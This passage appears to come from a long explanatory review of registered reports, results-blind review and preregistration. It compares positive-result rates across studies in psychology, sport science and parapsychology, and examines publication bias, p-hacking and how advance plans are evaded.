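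Referees at the journal found it hard to judge a proposal without tables of results. The editors took this as evidence of how much referees normally rely on them. The editors made the track permanent, but it drew fewer than 3 submissions a month, while the ordinary track drew over 100.

None of these schemes has shown by random assignment that hiding results changes what a journal publishes. *The present and future of peer review* explains that randomised trials are rare because journals have to randomise real submissions, consent is hard to obtain, and people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. In *The Registered Revisions Project*, the Center for Open Science is recruiting journals for randomised experiments on a related idea. When reviewers ask for new work, the authors submit a plan for it, and the editor decides on the plan before the new results exist.

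### Where it falls short of a registered report

Results-blind review of a finished study begins after the data have been analysed, while a registered report is reviewed before they are collected. Imagine 100 teams that each test whether a song changes how old people feel, when it has no effect, and that all p-hack as freely as in the worst case Simmons and colleagues simulated. About 61 teams get a significant result and 39 do not. A journal that accepts only significant results prints 61 false findings. A results-blind journal that accepts every study prints the same 61, along with 39 null results that give readers some reason for doubt. If the teams had used registered reports with a 5% significance level, there would be about 5 false findings and 95 null results.

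Blinded reviewers can expose some of the p-hacking. If the manuscript adjusts for father's age, they can ask for the unadjusted comparison, and nobody can accuse them of seeking a particular answer. But they can't ask about a third song that the authors dropped without mentioning it. Jacobs (2019) argues that blind selection reduces the opportunities for cherry-picking, and this is true when reviewers fix the plan before the analysis. For finished work, blind selection can only weaken the motive to cherry-pick, and only if the authors expected a results-blind review while they were analysing the data.

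If the 39 teams with null results never write them up, the results-blind journal prints 61 false findings and nothing else, just as its rival does. Button, Bal and colleagues cite a study that asked researchers why they had not written up null findings. Of the 26 who gave a reason, 15 said they saw little chance of publication. A journal that promises to ignore results might persuade some of them to submit. But *The role of results in deciding to publish* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023) suggests that considerable selection occurs before submission. Researchers were asked about two hypothetical studies, one with p = 0.02 and one with p = 0.26. Authors were 25 percentage points more likely to write up and submit the significant one. The gap was 14 points for reviewers' recommendations and 17 for editors' decisions. Few of those invited replied, and the evidence that authors differ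 from reviewers and editors was weak.

The trial by Emerson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A positive result made a reviewer only about 1.2 times as likely to recommend the paper, and three such reviewers in a row would raise the ratio to 1.8. Briggs and colleagues estimated that selection in political science favours significant results by a factor of ten to a hundred. The two studies cover different fields, and reviewers at stricter journals may favour positive results more strongly, but reviewers' preferences probably account for only a small part of the overall selection.

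### Which to choose

If data collection has not begun and the authors can wait, an editor should steer them towards a registered report. Foster and colleagues advise authors to submit at least three months before they collect the key outcomes, and ideally six months to a year. If the data exist but nobody has analysed them, as with one of the papers in Comparative Political Studies, the editor can still review the plan as a registered report, with appropriate precautions.

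Results-blind review suits studies that are already complete or that could not wait for Stage 1 review. Button, Bal and colleagues give the example of final-year undergraduate projects, whose timetable rarely leaves room for Stage 1. Results-blind review is most useful when the authors preregistered the study. If they did not, an editor should at least require a full list of the outcomes measured, the conditions run and the participants excluded. Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023), in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, proposed results-blind reviewing for computing research too.

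Hiding a paper's results from reviewers achieves little if the findings have already circulated widely. It also works poorly for studies whose contribution is the description of the data. Findley and colleagues received no qualitative submissions, and those of them who had worked in archives and interviewed policymakers doubted that anyone could describe such research without revealing its findings. A standard report is more sensible for these studies, provided the authors present the work as exploratory.

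## How often registered reports find what they predicted

Because journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results, these papers should contain more failed predictions than standard reports do. Several teams have checked this by counting how often each kind of paper supports its own hypotheses. Registered reports have had positive results less often in every such comparison so far, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which hypotheses the researchers counted and which standard reports they chose.

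### The first counts in psychology

The best-known comparison comes from Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*. They examined 71 registered reports in psychology, published by November 2018, and a random sample of 152 standard reports found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". To keep the coding simple, they checked only whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each paper. The results did so in 96% of the standard reports and 44% of the registered reports. With only 71 registered reports, chance could easily shift the 44% by about 12 percentage points in either direction, but the gap is 52 points.

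The 96% is the stranger of the two figures, because even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, they would need an average power of 96% to succeed that often, well above the conventional 80%. Broader surveys find somewhat lower but still very high rates. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share with positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

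Some later articles misreport the comparison. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* states that 66% of the registered reports had null results for their first hypothesis. The correct figure is 56%, as stated in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* makes a more consequential mistake, describing the standard reports as coming from the same outlets as the registered reports. Only three journals in the dataset published both kinds of paper, so part of the gap could reflect differences between journals.

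Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted hypotheses instead of papers. They began with a list of 127 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine that the Center for Open Science had compiled by September 2018, and kept 113 of them. These papers contained 296 separate hypotheses that the authors had clearly stated in advance, and the data failed to support 60.5% of them. The share was 66.0% for the 153 hypotheses in replications and 54.5% for the 143 in original research. (The guide's 66% may be a confusion with the replication figure, or just a typing error.)

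Allen and Mehler did not code any standard reports. They compared their 60.5% with published estimates that 5% to 20% of findings in the ordinary literature are null. In their *Correction* (2019), they traced those estimates to Fanelli's work and to a survey by Cristea and Ioannidis of p-values in the tables and figures of top science journals. The comparison is loose because a p-value in a table need not correspond to any hypothesis, and Allen and Mehler call it exploratory. They also tested their figure against a more generous 30%, and the difference was still far too large to be chance. Their confidence interval, 54.7% to 66.1%, is probably too narrow, because they calculated it as if the 296 hypotheses were independent, when the results for hypotheses within one study are often related.

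The two counts do not independently confirm each other. Both teams drew on the few registered reports that existed in autumn 2018, so many papers must appear in both counts.

### Matching papers by journal

O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, addressed the two main weaknesses of the earlier comparison, its reliance on first hypotheses and the difference in journals between the two groups. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields to two standard reports from the same journal and period. She looked for every prediction in each paper and recorded whether the results supported it fully, partly or not at all, keeping quotations to justify each judgement. Thirty registered reports and 99 standard reports contained no identifiable hypothesis, which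 left 140 registered reports and 241 standard reports.

For each paper, O'Mahony calculated the share of hypotheses that the results supported, and then compared the two groups. On average, registered reports fully supported 35% of their hypotheses and standard reports 62%. Counting partial support as well raised the figures to 46% and 78%. The results clearly failed to support 51% of hypotheses in the average registered report, against 17% in the average standard report. (The remaining few were too unclear to classify.)

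O'Mahony regards this as very similar to Scheel and colleagues' result, because the median registered report found at least partial support for half of its hypotheses and the median standard report supported all of them. The averages are less similar. On the more generous coding, the gap is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. Nearly all of the difference comes from the standard reports (78% in O'Mahony's data and 96% in the earlier study), since the figures for registered reports are almost the same (46% and 44%).

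That disagreement has at least two plausible explanations. Journals that offer registered reports may also hold their ordinary papers to higher standards, in which case matching by journal would lower the figure for standard reports. Scheel and colleagues also suspected that standard reports tend to list a successful hypothesis first, while registered reports follow the order in their plan. Counting only first hypotheses would then exaggerate the gap.

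The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. O'Mahony expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly, since reviewers had examined them at Stage 1, but found no difference. In both groups, a little over two-thirds of the hypotheses in the average paper were explicit, and O'Mahony had to infer the rest from research questions or stated aims. Someone reading the whole paper can usually tell whether it is a registered report. That knowledge could influence borderline decisions, though it would have to influence a great many of them to produce a gap of around 30 points.

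### Sport and exercise science

*Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked outside psychology, at sport and exercise science, and was itself a registered report. The team screened 4,693 records but found only ten registered reports with at least one hypothesis, which they matched by journal and year to 59 standard reports.

When Tsai and colleagues counted only each paper's first hypothesis, the results supported 7 of 10 (70%) in registered reports and 51 of 59 (86%) in standard reports. They call this difference "marginally significant" (p = 0.095), but it is inconclusive. An ordinary two-sided test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.19, so theirs was apparently one-sided. When they counted all hypotheses, the results supported 54% of 41 in registered reports and 79% of 162 in standard reports. Chance would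 rarely produce this difference if the hypotheses were independent, but the 41 come from only ten papers, and one or two unusual studies could change the result considerably.

First hypotheses were supported more often than the full set in both kinds of paper, which fits the suspicion that authors list supported hypotheses first. But the gap was larger in the registered reports (16 points against 7), the opposite of what Scheel and colleagues expected. With ten papers, the difference may well be noise.

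*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,006 original research articles that 19 sports science journals published in 2024. Authors had preregistered 201 of them, or 10%. About 60% of the articles stated a hypothesis, and the results fully supported it in 55.5% of those.

Much of the difference between that figure and the 86% that Tsai and colleagues found for standard reports probably comes from how the two teams coded mixed results. Bennett and colleagues put articles in which only some of the hypotheses were supported into a separate category. If those count as positive, the share rises to 83% overall, and to 85% among articles that were not preregistered. Neither way of scoring is obviously right, because a paper in which one of five predictions came true and one in which four did would both count as partly supported.

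| Articles with a hypothesis | Preregistered (134) | Not preregistered (1,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Partly supported | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Not supported | 28.4% | 14.8% |

Bennett and colleagues concluded that the difference in rates of full support, though statistically significant, was too small to matter in practice. It may matter more than they concluded, because preregistered articles in their data were almost twice as likely to report no support at all. A gap of that size would hardly ever arise by chance in a sample this large. The comparison may also understate the difference slightly, because preregistration was most common in the highest-ranked journals, which had the highest rate of supported hypotheses.

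But in 93 of the 134 articles (69%), the preregistration contained either no hypothesis or a different one from the article. The count therefore shows how papers labelled as preregistered turn out, but it is weak evidence of what happens when researchers commit to a prediction and stick to it.

### Preregistration in psychology and medicine

Counts in psychology have found positive results less often in preregistered studies than in others, but the gaps are smaller than those for registered reports. Wiseman and Watt (2026) review several of these counts in *Study preregistration*. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) looked at the first result relevant to each paper's main question and found that it was positive in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others. Their comparison group was unusually broad, drawn from 90 psychology journals. Toth and colleagues (2021) counted all formally stated hypotheses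 and chose comparison studies mainly from the same journal issues. They found positive results for 48% of the hypotheses in preregistered studies and 66% of those in the comparison studies.

Both teams mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations, so their figures can't show how much either practice contributes. A later comparison of 193 matched pairs, which excluded registered reports, found no significant difference, with about 68% positive results in both groups.

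Medicine has a longer history of registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease from before and after 2000, when the US National Institutes of Health began to require researchers to register key parts of their plans. They found significant effects in 57% of the earlier trials and 8% of the later ones. But other things in medicine changed around the same time, and another study that Wiseman and Watt cite found no difference in outcomes between registered and unregistered trials.

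### Why parapsychology is informative

Nobody knows how many of the tested hypotheses are true, so all these comparisons can show that the two literatures differ but not how far either is from the truth. If 44% of first hypotheses in registered reports succeed, it might be that about half of psychologists' predictions are true and the studies detect most of the real effects. Or more of the predictions might be true and the studies might miss many of them.

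Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, can give a rough idea of how often researchers report effects that don't exist. Most scientists think psychic abilities are not real. If they are right, every positive result in the field is a false positive. About 5% of studies should get one by chance, and a share much higher than that must come from p-hacking, selective publication or some other fault. The field is therefore rather like the Beatles experiment repeated hundreds of times by people who hoped to find an effect.

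It also has the oldest record of registered reports. From 1976, the European Journal of Parapsychology encouraged authors to submit their designs before collecting data, and decided then whether to publish. Martin Johnson, the psychologist who devised the policy, wanted to prevent both publication bias and what Kerr later named HARKing. The procedure was simpler than the modern one, with no second review after the study. The journal apparently did not keep the original plans, so nobody can check how closely authors followed them.

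Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot analysed this record in *Registered Reports* (2019). An assistant removed the front page of each paper, which showed whether it was a registered report, and shuffled the papers. Two of the researchers then coded them without knowing which were which, a precaution few other counts have taken. The 25 registered reports tested 131 hypotheses, and 11 of the results (8.4%) were statistically significant. The 35 standard reports tested 232, and 66 (28.4%) were significant. Neither the type of psychic ability studied nor the date of publication explained the difference.

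If psychic abilities do not exist, chance alone would produce six or seven significant results in the registered reports and about twelve in the standard reports. The registered reports came reasonably close, and the confidence interval for their rate of significant results (4.0% to 16.8%) includes the 5% expected by chance. The standard reports had more than five times as many significant results as chance would produce.

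Wiseman and Watt have since done a similar analysis of a newer scheme, a study registry at the University of Edinburgh. The registry does not promise publication, but it is stricter than most. Its administrators review every confirmatory plan and have asked for changes to nearly all of them. They then post each plan publicly online, where the researchers can't alter, hide or withdraw it once testing has begun. Watt helped found the registry, so she is evaluating her own work.

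By November 2025 the registry held 53 confirmatory studies, 38 of which had posted results. These 38 tested 100 hypotheses and found significant support for 16. Wiseman and Watt compared them with every eligible study without preregistration that had appeared in the same nine journals over the same period. Those studies tested 204 hypotheses and found support for 95, or 46.6%. Because hypotheses in the same experiment may succeed or fail together, Wiseman and Watt also counted the experiments with at least one significant result. These made up 33% of the preregistered group and 63% of the other.

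The preregistered studies still succeeded more often than chance would predict. If none of the predicted effects were real, about 5 of the 100 hypotheses should have been significant, but the confidence interval for the observed share runs from 9.4% to 24.7%. The experiments averaged 2.4 hypotheses each, so by the formula for repeated attempts, no more than about 12% of experiments should have had at least one significant result by chance.

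Missing studies explain only part of this excess. Fifteen of the 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results, including eight still outstanding and five that the researchers had abandoned. If all 15 had tested the usual number of hypotheses and found nothing, the share would fall from 16% to about 11%. Wiseman and Watt also mention faults that a registered plan does not prevent, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up the answer through their ordinary senses.

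They advise caution about the comparison because studies were not randomly assigned to the registry, so the two groups may differ in power, quality or opportunities for fraud. Still, differences in power matter less here than elsewhere, because a larger sample does not make a false positive more likely. Someone who believes in psychic abilities could appeal to differences in power, but would then have to explain why the effects appear about three times as often when researchers have not committed to a plan.

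Parapsychology can't show how well registered reports detect effects that do exist, because a journal that suppressed every positive result would also look excellent by this test.

### Which figures are comparable

The table brings the counts together. "At least partly" means that the researchers counted partial support as a positive result.

| Source | What the percentages measure | Registered reports or preregistered studies | Comparison group |
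|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered reports** | | | |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Papers whose first hypothesis succeeded | 44% of 71 | 96% of 152 |
| Allen and Mehler, psychology and biomedicine | Hypotheses supported | 39.5% of 296 | 80–95%, from other surveys |
| O'Mahony, psychology and health | Average share of a paper's hypotheses fully supported | 35% (140 papers) | 62% (241 papers) |
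| | The same, at least partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport and exercise | Papers whose first hypothesis succeeded | 70% of 10 | 86% of 59 |
| | Hypotheses supported | 54% of 41 | 79% of 162 |
| Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, parapsychology | Hypotheses with a significant result | 8.4% of 131 | 28.4% of 232 |
| **Preregistered studies, some including registered reports** | | | |
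| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Papers whose first key result was positive | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues, psychology | Formal hypotheses supported | 48% | 66% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Papers with full support | 45.5% of 134 | 56.7% of 1,072 |
| | The same, at least partly supported | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Hypotheses with a significant result | 16% of 100 | 46.6% of 204 |

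O'Mahony's figures and the all-hypotheses count by Tsai and colleagues are the most useful to compare, because both are based on standard reports from the same journals as the registered reports and both were meant to cover every hypothesis. The gap between standard and registered reports is 27 or 32 points in O'Mahony's figures, depending on how one treats partial support, and 25 points in the count by Tsai and colleagues. O'Mahony's sample is far larger and deserves more weight, so around 30 points is a better estimate for these fields than the 52 points that authors usually quote.

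Outside parapsychology, the figures for registered reports run from about 40% to 54%, excluding O'Mahony's strict count and the first hypotheses of the ten sports papers. The figures for standard reports vary more because they depend on the choice of journals and on whether researchers count the first hypothesis or all of them. Anyone testing whether a new field resembles psychology should therefore code a fresh set of standard reports from that field, by the same rules as the registered reports, instead of using the 96%.

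The preregistration rows aren't comparable with the registered report rows, since most of the preregistering authors had no promise of publication and many had vague plans. The 45.5% from sports science is close to the 44% from psychology by coincidence, because Bennett and colleagues required full support and Scheel and colleagues looked at a single hypothesis. The similarity therefore doesn't show that preregistration works as well as a registered report. The parapsychology percentages are roughly comparable with each other, but they are low because of the subject. If only 8% of a psychology journal's registered reports found what they predicted, its editors would have good reason to worry about the authors' theories or the power of their studies.

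## What explains the gap in positive results

Registered reports are designed to make it harder for authors to hide or rework failed predictions, which may be why they have fewer positive results. Other differences from standard papers might also contribute to the gap. Registered reports include more replications, and their authors may choose riskier hypotheses, work more carefully or run studies with different power. We can't tell these explanations apart by counting positive results, but we can use simple arithmetic to limit how much of the gap each could explain.

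### The positive rate to expect without selection

Suppose that each study tests one hypothesis, that nobody p-hacks and that journals publish every result. Let π be the share of hypotheses that are true. A study of a true hypothesis gets a positive result with a probability equal to its power, and a study of a false one does so with probability α. The expected share of positive results is therefore

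π × power + (1 − π) × α

With 90% power and α at 5%, the expected share of positive results is 0.05 + 0.85π, where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If 44% of results are positive, as Scheel and colleagues found in registered reports, then π is about 0.46, so slightly under half of the hypotheses are true. Because their sample was small, values of π from about 0.32 to 0.60 would also fit.

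With the assumed power of 90%, the expected rate of positive results could not exceed 90%, even if every tested hypothesis were true. The rate in standard reports was 96%, so some null results must have disappeared before publication.

The number of null results that disappeared depends on π in the standard reports. Let R be the positive rate before any selection, and suppose journals publish every positive result but only a fraction f of the null ones. The published positive rate is then R / (R + f(1 − R)). Setting this to 96% and solving for f gives the third column of the table. The last column assumes instead that journals publish everything, and shows how many null results authors would have to turn into positive ones.

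| True hypotheses in standard reports (π) | Positive rate before selection (R) | Null results published, if nobody reworks them | Null results reworked into positive ones, if journals publish everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, as in registered reports | 44% | 3% | 93% |
| 70% | 65% | 8% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% | 38% | 60% |

If standard reports test the same mix of hypotheses as registered reports, only about 3% of null results from standard studies were published. This estimate doesn't depend on the assumed 90% power, as long as power is the same in both kinds of paper, because the 44% positive rate comes directly from the registered reports.

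The calculation also assumes that the registered reports are free of selection, which is probably not quite true. Authors can withdraw after in-principle acceptance, and they still have some reason to want a positive result. O'Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses were cited more, even among registered reports. If the true rate of positive results is below 44%, journals published an even smaller share of null results than the calculation suggests.

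### Missing studies or reworked ones

A null result can disappear because nobody publishes the study, or because the author p-hacks until the result is positive. The published literature looks the same in both cases, so the 3% may reflect p-hacking as well as unpublished studies.

P-hacking is unlikely to account for the whole gap. In the worst case that Simmons and colleagues simulated, it raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%, converting 59% of null results into positive ones. To explain the whole gap, it would have to convert 93%, as the first row of the table shows. If researchers converted 59% of all null results in standard reports, the positive rate would rise from 44% to 77%, and it would reach 96% if journals published about 14% of the remaining null results. HARKing has no such limit, because a researcher who writes the hypothesis after seeing the results can always choose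 one that they confirm.

O'Mahony looked for HARKing in 12 registered reports and 12 standard reports, and found some signs of it, but only in the standard reports. That is too few papers to show how common it is. Her larger sample offers indirect evidence. Among papers with at least one hypothesis, 71% of registered reports included exploratory analyses, compared with 43% of standard reports, and the registered reports separated them more clearly from confirmatory analyses. Researchers may explore more when they write registered reports. But if some standard reports present exploratory findings as predictions, each of those findings counts as a supported hypothesis, whereas in a registered report it would not count at all. This could also explain why O'Mahony found hypotheses just as easy to identify in standard reports, since, as she points out, a hypothesis written to fit the results can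 be very clear.

She also recorded manipulation checks, which test whether a procedure worked as intended or whether participants were paying attention. About a third of registered reports included one, compared with 18% of standard reports. On average, 77% of the checks in a registered report succeeded, against 95% in a standard report. The difference suggests that researchers leave failed checks out of standard reports, or abandon the studies in which they occurred. The failed checks also make the 44% harder to interpret. A study can miss a real effect if its manipulation fails, so some null results in registered reports may come from procedures that didn't work.

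Studies with ordinary preregistration, which restricts the analysis without promising publication, don't settle how much of the gap comes from p-hacking and how much from publication bias. In the comparison of 193 matched pairs that excluded registered reports, preregistered studies had positive results about as often as the others. This could mean that the promise of publication matters more than the plan, but it could equally mean that the plans were too vague to prevent p-hacking.

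### Replications

Researchers often replicate findings they doubt, so one would expect replications to fail more often than original studies. *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 conference talk by Scheel, covered an earlier sample of 68 registered reports, 42 of which contained replications. The first hypothesis was supported in 36% of those 42 and in 54% of the 26 original studies, though a difference of this size could easily be chance in such a small sample (p = 0.112). None of the 142 standard reports contained a replication.

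Leaving out the replications narrows the gap in that sample from 53 points to 42, so they account for about a fifth of it. They account for even less in the final sample, where O'Mahony gives a positive-result rate of about 50% for original research, still 46 points below the rate for standard reports.

Replications were also more common among the registered reports in O'Mahony's own sample. Direct replications of other people's work appeared in 28% of registered reports and 3% of standard reports, and looser ones in 22% and 13%. Counts by Allen and Mehler and by Scheel suggest that replications succeed 12 to 18 percentage points less often than original research. If so, the higher share of replications among registered reports would account for roughly 4 to 6 points of the gap in positive results, which is about 30 points.

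### Riskier hypotheses

In-principle acceptance protects authors whose predictions fail, so they may save their more doubtful ideas for registered reports. In the formula, π would then be lower for registered reports than for standard ones. This difference can't explain the 96% without some selection. The last row of the table shows that even if every hypothesis in the standard reports were true, journals would have published only about 38% of the null results.

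Riskier hypotheses could explain much more of the gap that O'Mahony found within the same journals. Counting partial support as positive, her rates were 46% for registered reports and 78% for standard reports. With 90% power, these correspond to values of π of about 0.48 and 0.86. It is at least conceivable that researchers test hypotheses which are true about half the time in one format and six times out of seven in the other. But the explanation also needs high power. If standard reports had less than 78% power, they couldn't reach a 78% positive rate honestly even with nothing but true hypotheses. (Counting partial support relaxes this limit somewhat, since a hypothesis with several parts has several chances to succeed.)

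Parapsychology allows a cleaner test because, if psychic abilities don't exist, π is zero in both kinds of paper. Riskier hypotheses therefore can't explain the 20-point gap in the parapsychology journal that Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot studied in *Registered Reports*. That result doesn't show how much riskier hypotheses contribute to the gap in mainstream psychology, where some hypotheses are more likely to be true than others.

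A direct test would have experts estimate how plausible each hypothesis is without knowing the paper's format or result. O'Mahony's data contain only a weak substitute, the share of papers that test competing hypotheses, where at least one prediction is expected to fail. These papers made up about 8% of each group, so they don't help to explain the gap.

### Different power

Differences in statistical power probably make the gap harder to explain. About half of the registered reports in O'Mahony's sample chose their sample size with a statistical method, compared with 14% of standard reports. The median sample before exclusions was 147 people in registered reports and 91 in standard reports. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, 147 people would give about 86% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and 91 people would give about 66%. If both kinds of paper tested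 the same mix of hypotheses, the standard reports should have had about 9 percentage points fewer positive results.

The difference in sample size was less certain after exclusions (141 against 96, p = 0.13). Registered reports may also test smaller effects, which would offset some of the advantage of larger samples. Smaller effects are likely in replications, since the original effects are often inflated. Half of the registered reports had no statistical basis for their sample size, so 90% is probably too high an estimate of their average power. If their power was lower, the 44% rate of positive results would imply that more of their hypotheses were true.

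### Different authors, and how reviewers rated their work

Researchers who choose registered reports may be more careful whichever format they use. The two groups do not seem to differ much in seniority. Early-career researchers were first authors on 56% of the registered reports in O'Mahony's sample and 52% of the standard reports. But a job title is a poor measure of how careful someone is, and it would be better to compare the same people's work in both formats.

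Soderberg and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison for research quality, which the Center for Open Science summarised in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). They chose 29 published registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 standard papers. Half of the standard papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics and appeared in the same journals at about the same time.

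The team recruited 353 researchers as reviewers and gave each of them one registered report and one matched paper from their area of expertise, in random order. The papers were partly blinded, and the reviewers rated them on 19 criteria in three steps:

- They read the introduction, the preliminary evidence and the methods of the paper's last study, and rated 8 criteria, including the rigour of the methods, the importance of the question and its novelty.
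- They read the results and discussion of that study, and rated 7 more, including the rigour of the analysis and the importance of the findings.
- They read the title and abstract, and gave 4 final ratings, including overall quality and whether the findings would inspire new research.

On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. They were small for novelty and for inspiring new research, where the estimates were also compatible with a slight advantage for standard papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* likewise lists novelty and creativity as the two criteria without a difference.

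Reviewers gave the first eight ratings before they saw any outcomes, so a preference for positive results couldn't have influenced them. In those ratings, they judged the methods of the registered reports to be more rigorous. This makes it less likely that registered reports find fewer positive results because of careless work.

Comparing papers by the same authors removes only part of the difference between the groups. O'Mahony cites figures from the same study showing that 90% of the registered reports included some kind of plan for choosing the sample size, compared with 29% of the standard papers by the same authors and 17% of the standard papers from the same journals. The authors' own standard papers also had a larger median sample (118 people) than those from the same journals (78). So these authors seem somewhat more careful than their colleagues, yet they planned their samples far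 more often when they wrote registered reports.

Even the comparison within authors is observational. A researcher may choose a registered report for the project they have thought about most, and submit a hurried side project as a standard paper. The sample contained only 29 registered reports, all from the format's early years, and reviewers might have recognised some despite the blinding. Their ratings also measure how good a paper looks to an expert, not whether its conclusions are true. Some of the team worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. Kevin Esterling, a co-author, acknowledged that standard papers might do better on qualities the study didn't assess.

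### The randomised trial

Random assignment would deal with most of these objections by balancing authors and hypotheses across the formats. In *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed a randomised trial of registered reports. According to HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*, the US National Science Foundation awarded the Center for Open Science $750,000 for the trial, with the grant due to run from September 2022 to August 2026. The team planned to work with journals to test the format under realistic conditions, but the award summary contains no details of how they would assign studies or measure outcomes.

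The trial does not appear to have reported any results. The same grant now funds the Center for Open Science's randomised trial of registered revisions, the plans that authors submit when reviewers request new work. The main outcome is the time from submission to final decision, but the team also records how often papers report null results. By the end of May 2025, 141 authors had agreed to take part in a pilot with seven journals. The journals had randomised 24 manuscripts, 5 of which had reached a final decision.

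This trial can't explain the gap between registered and standard reports, whatever its results, because researchers enter it with finished studies. A trial that could explain the gap would recruit researchers before they collect data, assign them to one format or the other, and obtain the results of every study, published or not. In the standard group, the difference in the rate of positive results between completed and published studies would measure publication bias. The difference in that rate between completed studies in the two groups would show the combined effect of less p-hacking, less HARKing and better designs.

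### Why fewer positive results do not mean better research

An editor could easily lower a journal's positive rate by accepting smaller studies or less plausible hypotheses. If 46% of the tested hypotheses are true (π = 0.46), cutting power from 90% to 25% would reduce the expected positive rate from 44% to 14%, and the studies would miss three-quarters of the real effects they tested for.

Very different research can produce the same positive rate. The next table shows two sets of unbiased studies, both with α at 5%, that find positive results 44% of the time.

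| | 90% power | 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that are true | 46% | 87% |
| Positive results that are correct | 94% | 98% |
| Null results that miss a real effect | 8% | 77% |

About three in four null results in the second set are false negatives. Positive results are slightly more reliable there, but only because most of the hypotheses were true to begin with.

A high positive rate can also occur without bias. Researchers who test well-supported predictions with large samples should usually find what they predicted, so an unbiased literature in a field with mature theories might have a positive rate of 80%.

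The counts also group null results together, though some are much more informative than others. Under the plan for the felt-age experiment, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would rule out any effect as large as 0.3, while a difference of 0.16 would be inconclusive. A coder who asks only whether the results supported the hypothesis would record both as failures.

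## How advance plans are evaded, and how to check a study against its plan

In the 193 matched pairs of psychology studies, preregistered studies had positive results about as often as the others, perhaps because the plans did not restrict their authors much. Authors can write a plan so vague that any analysis would fit it, or write a precise one and depart from it without saying so. They can also register a plan when they already have a good idea of the results, in which case the paper may match the plan perfectly.

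### Plans that rule out too little

Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, examined 195 plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016. (These fields call a detailed preregistration a pre-analysis plan.) To judge whether a plan defined a variable clearly, they used a test from the economist Benjamin Olken. A definition passes if two programmers given the plan could each prepare the variable without asking a question and get the same result.

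Most plans were clear on the basics. Ofosu and Posner judged 77% of main outcomes and 93% of treatments to be clear, and 90% of plans stated clear hypotheses. The plans were much weaker on the details that p-hackers exploit.

| What the plan specified | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| The exact statistical model | 68% |
| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing data or dropouts | 25% |
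| What to do if the groups differ at the outset | 20% |
| What to do about people who don't comply with the treatment | 13% |
| What to do about outliers | 8% |

When a plan contained a rule for missing data, non-compliance or outliers, the paper always followed it. Authors seem to follow exact rules, but they don't write many of them.

A gap of this kind is easy to miss because the wording can sound definite. If the plan for the felt-age experiment had promised to compare the two groups "controlling for demographic characteristics", the researchers could still have seen what an adjustment for father's age did before deciding whether to make it. A reader can test a plan by trying to name a reasonable analysis that it forbids.

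A plan can also permit too much by listing too many hypotheses. Of the plans Ofosu and Posner read, 29% had more than 20 hypotheses and 8% had more than 50. If no real effects exist, 50 independent tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of producing at least one significant result. Only 29% of the plans with more than five hypotheses committed the authors to correcting for the number of tests. Many plans separated primary hypotheses from secondary ones, but a fifth of those still had more than 20 primary hypotheses.

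Nobody can foresee every problem, and trying to takes a lot of time. A laboratory can instead adopt standing rules for situations that its plans don't mention. 3% of the plans relied on such rules.

### Undisclosed changes and dropped hypotheses

Ofosu and Posner also compared 93 of the plans with the resulting papers. In 14 cases the authors used a different statistical model from the one they registered, and only one paper mentioned the change. In 18% of the papers the authors tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and 82% of those papers did not disclose this. More than a third of the papers left out at least one primary hypothesis, and the median paper omitted a quarter of all the hypotheses in its plan.

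Not all of these departures are deliberate, since editors ask for shorter papers and reviewers request new analyses. But if only one in 14 changed models is disclosed, readers can't rely on a paper alone to learn where the study departed from its plan.

Brain research has a similar record. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson and his team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Of these, 92 had led to published papers. The team scored how well each paper matched its plan on eight items, such as the sample size and the rules for excluding data. Only 15 (16%) matched completely, and the average match was 60%.

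These figures measure how faithfully authors reported what they planned, which is not the same as bias. A paper fails the strict test even if it omits only a harmless detail of the procedure. Clayson doesn't suspect fraud, and thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes that seem unimportant. He adds that nobody really knows how much many of these choices affect the results.

### Late plans, spare plans and pilot work

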